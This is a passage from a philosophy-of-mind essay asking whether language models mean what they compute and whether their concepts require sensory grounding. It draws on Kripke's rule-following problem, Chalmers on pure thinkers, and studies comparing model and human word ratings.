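The rule may turn out not to be addition. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave models longer sums than they were trained on. The models were almost always correct up to the training length, but their accuracy collapsed beyond it. The researchers tried six remedies from earlier work, and many helped, but none eliminated the collapse. A model that can run a program may avoid the problem, although a sceptic could then ask what the plus sign in the program means.

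Even if the weights determine which rule a network computes, they don't determine which rule it means. If a network meant whatever it computed, it could never make a mistake. By the same reasoning, the man who forgets to carry would be right that 19 + 19 is 28. Kripke similarly argued that calculating machines can break down, and that nothing in the machine alone determines which of its answers are errors.

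Suppose engineers train one network to add, and it gets long sums wrong. They train another to give exactly the answers that the first one gives, including the wrong ones, and the two happen to end up with the same weights. Those wrong answers are mistakes for the first network but not for the second. A theory based on training can explain this difference, because the second network's training rewarded those answers. But it can't explain what would count as a mistake for sums unlike any in either network's training, because that training is finite too.

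Kripke's own solution, as Barman and colleagues describe it, is that an answer is right if it survives a community's practice of correction. They doubt that this helps a model, because it is tested only on a fixed set of questions, whereas other speakers keep correcting a person. The difference is smaller for a chatbot whose developers use people's complaints to retrain it.

### Thinkers without senses

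In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues that there could be pure thinkers, who can think without being able to sense anything, although there would be significant limits on what they could think about. One example is Kriegel's character Zoe, who has no sensory experience but thinks about mathematics. Chalmers therefore rejects some philosophers' argument that language models can't think because thinking requires senses, but he doesn't claim that current models do think.

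Pure thinkers' thoughts would be true or false and would get their content from the inferences that connect them. Chalmers contrasts this with the view of Piantadosi and Hill, who propose conceptual role as an alternative to reference and truth. Kriegel uses Zoe to argue that thinking has its own feel. Chalmers is sympathetic but notes that pure thinkers could exist even if thinking has no feel of its own.

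If there could be pure thinkers, who have never had a sensation, then a person's sensory history does not fix what they are thinking. Two pure thinkers would have the same sensory history, but one could be thinking that there is a largest prime number while the other thinks that there isn't. The example doesn't depend on a distant planet or an unusual community, and an internalist can accept it.

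The obvious reply, and presumably Hume's, is that pure thinkers are impossible. Chalmers also acknowledges that strong externalists may deny that pure thinkers think at all. Pure thought is most plausible in mathematics, which seems to require neither sensations nor surroundings. It is much less clear that a pure thinker could think about trees, because its inferences about them might fit something else equally well.

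### Comparing human and model concepts

A language model's concepts might also differ from a person's because the model has no senses. Qihui Xu and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, an early version of which appeared in 2023 as *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* They asked models to rate 4,442 words and compared the answers with two existing sets of human ratings. In one set, 829 people rated features such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing each word was. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experienced what each word stood for through each sense and through actions with parts of the body such as the hands and mouth.

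The models matched people best on features that had little to do with the senses or movement. The match was weaker on sensory features and weakest on those related to movement. Models also trained on images matched people more closely on visual features.

Newer models still seem to ground abstract concepts differently from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated with 21 models two experiments in which people had listed the properties of concepts, and found a large and consistent gap. Using sparse autoencoders, it also found features related to the senses, inner states and social life inside two models. So models may encode some of this information without using it as people do when they list properties.

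Both studies compare answers, not what the words refer to. Suppose a model gives "thyme" a very low rating for smell. For Piantadosi and Hill, the model would lack part of the human concept, because its word would relate differently to other concepts. For Mandelkern and Linzen, the model could still refer to thyme, as Luke refers to Peano. The low rating would be a mistake about thyme only if the model's word referred to thyme.
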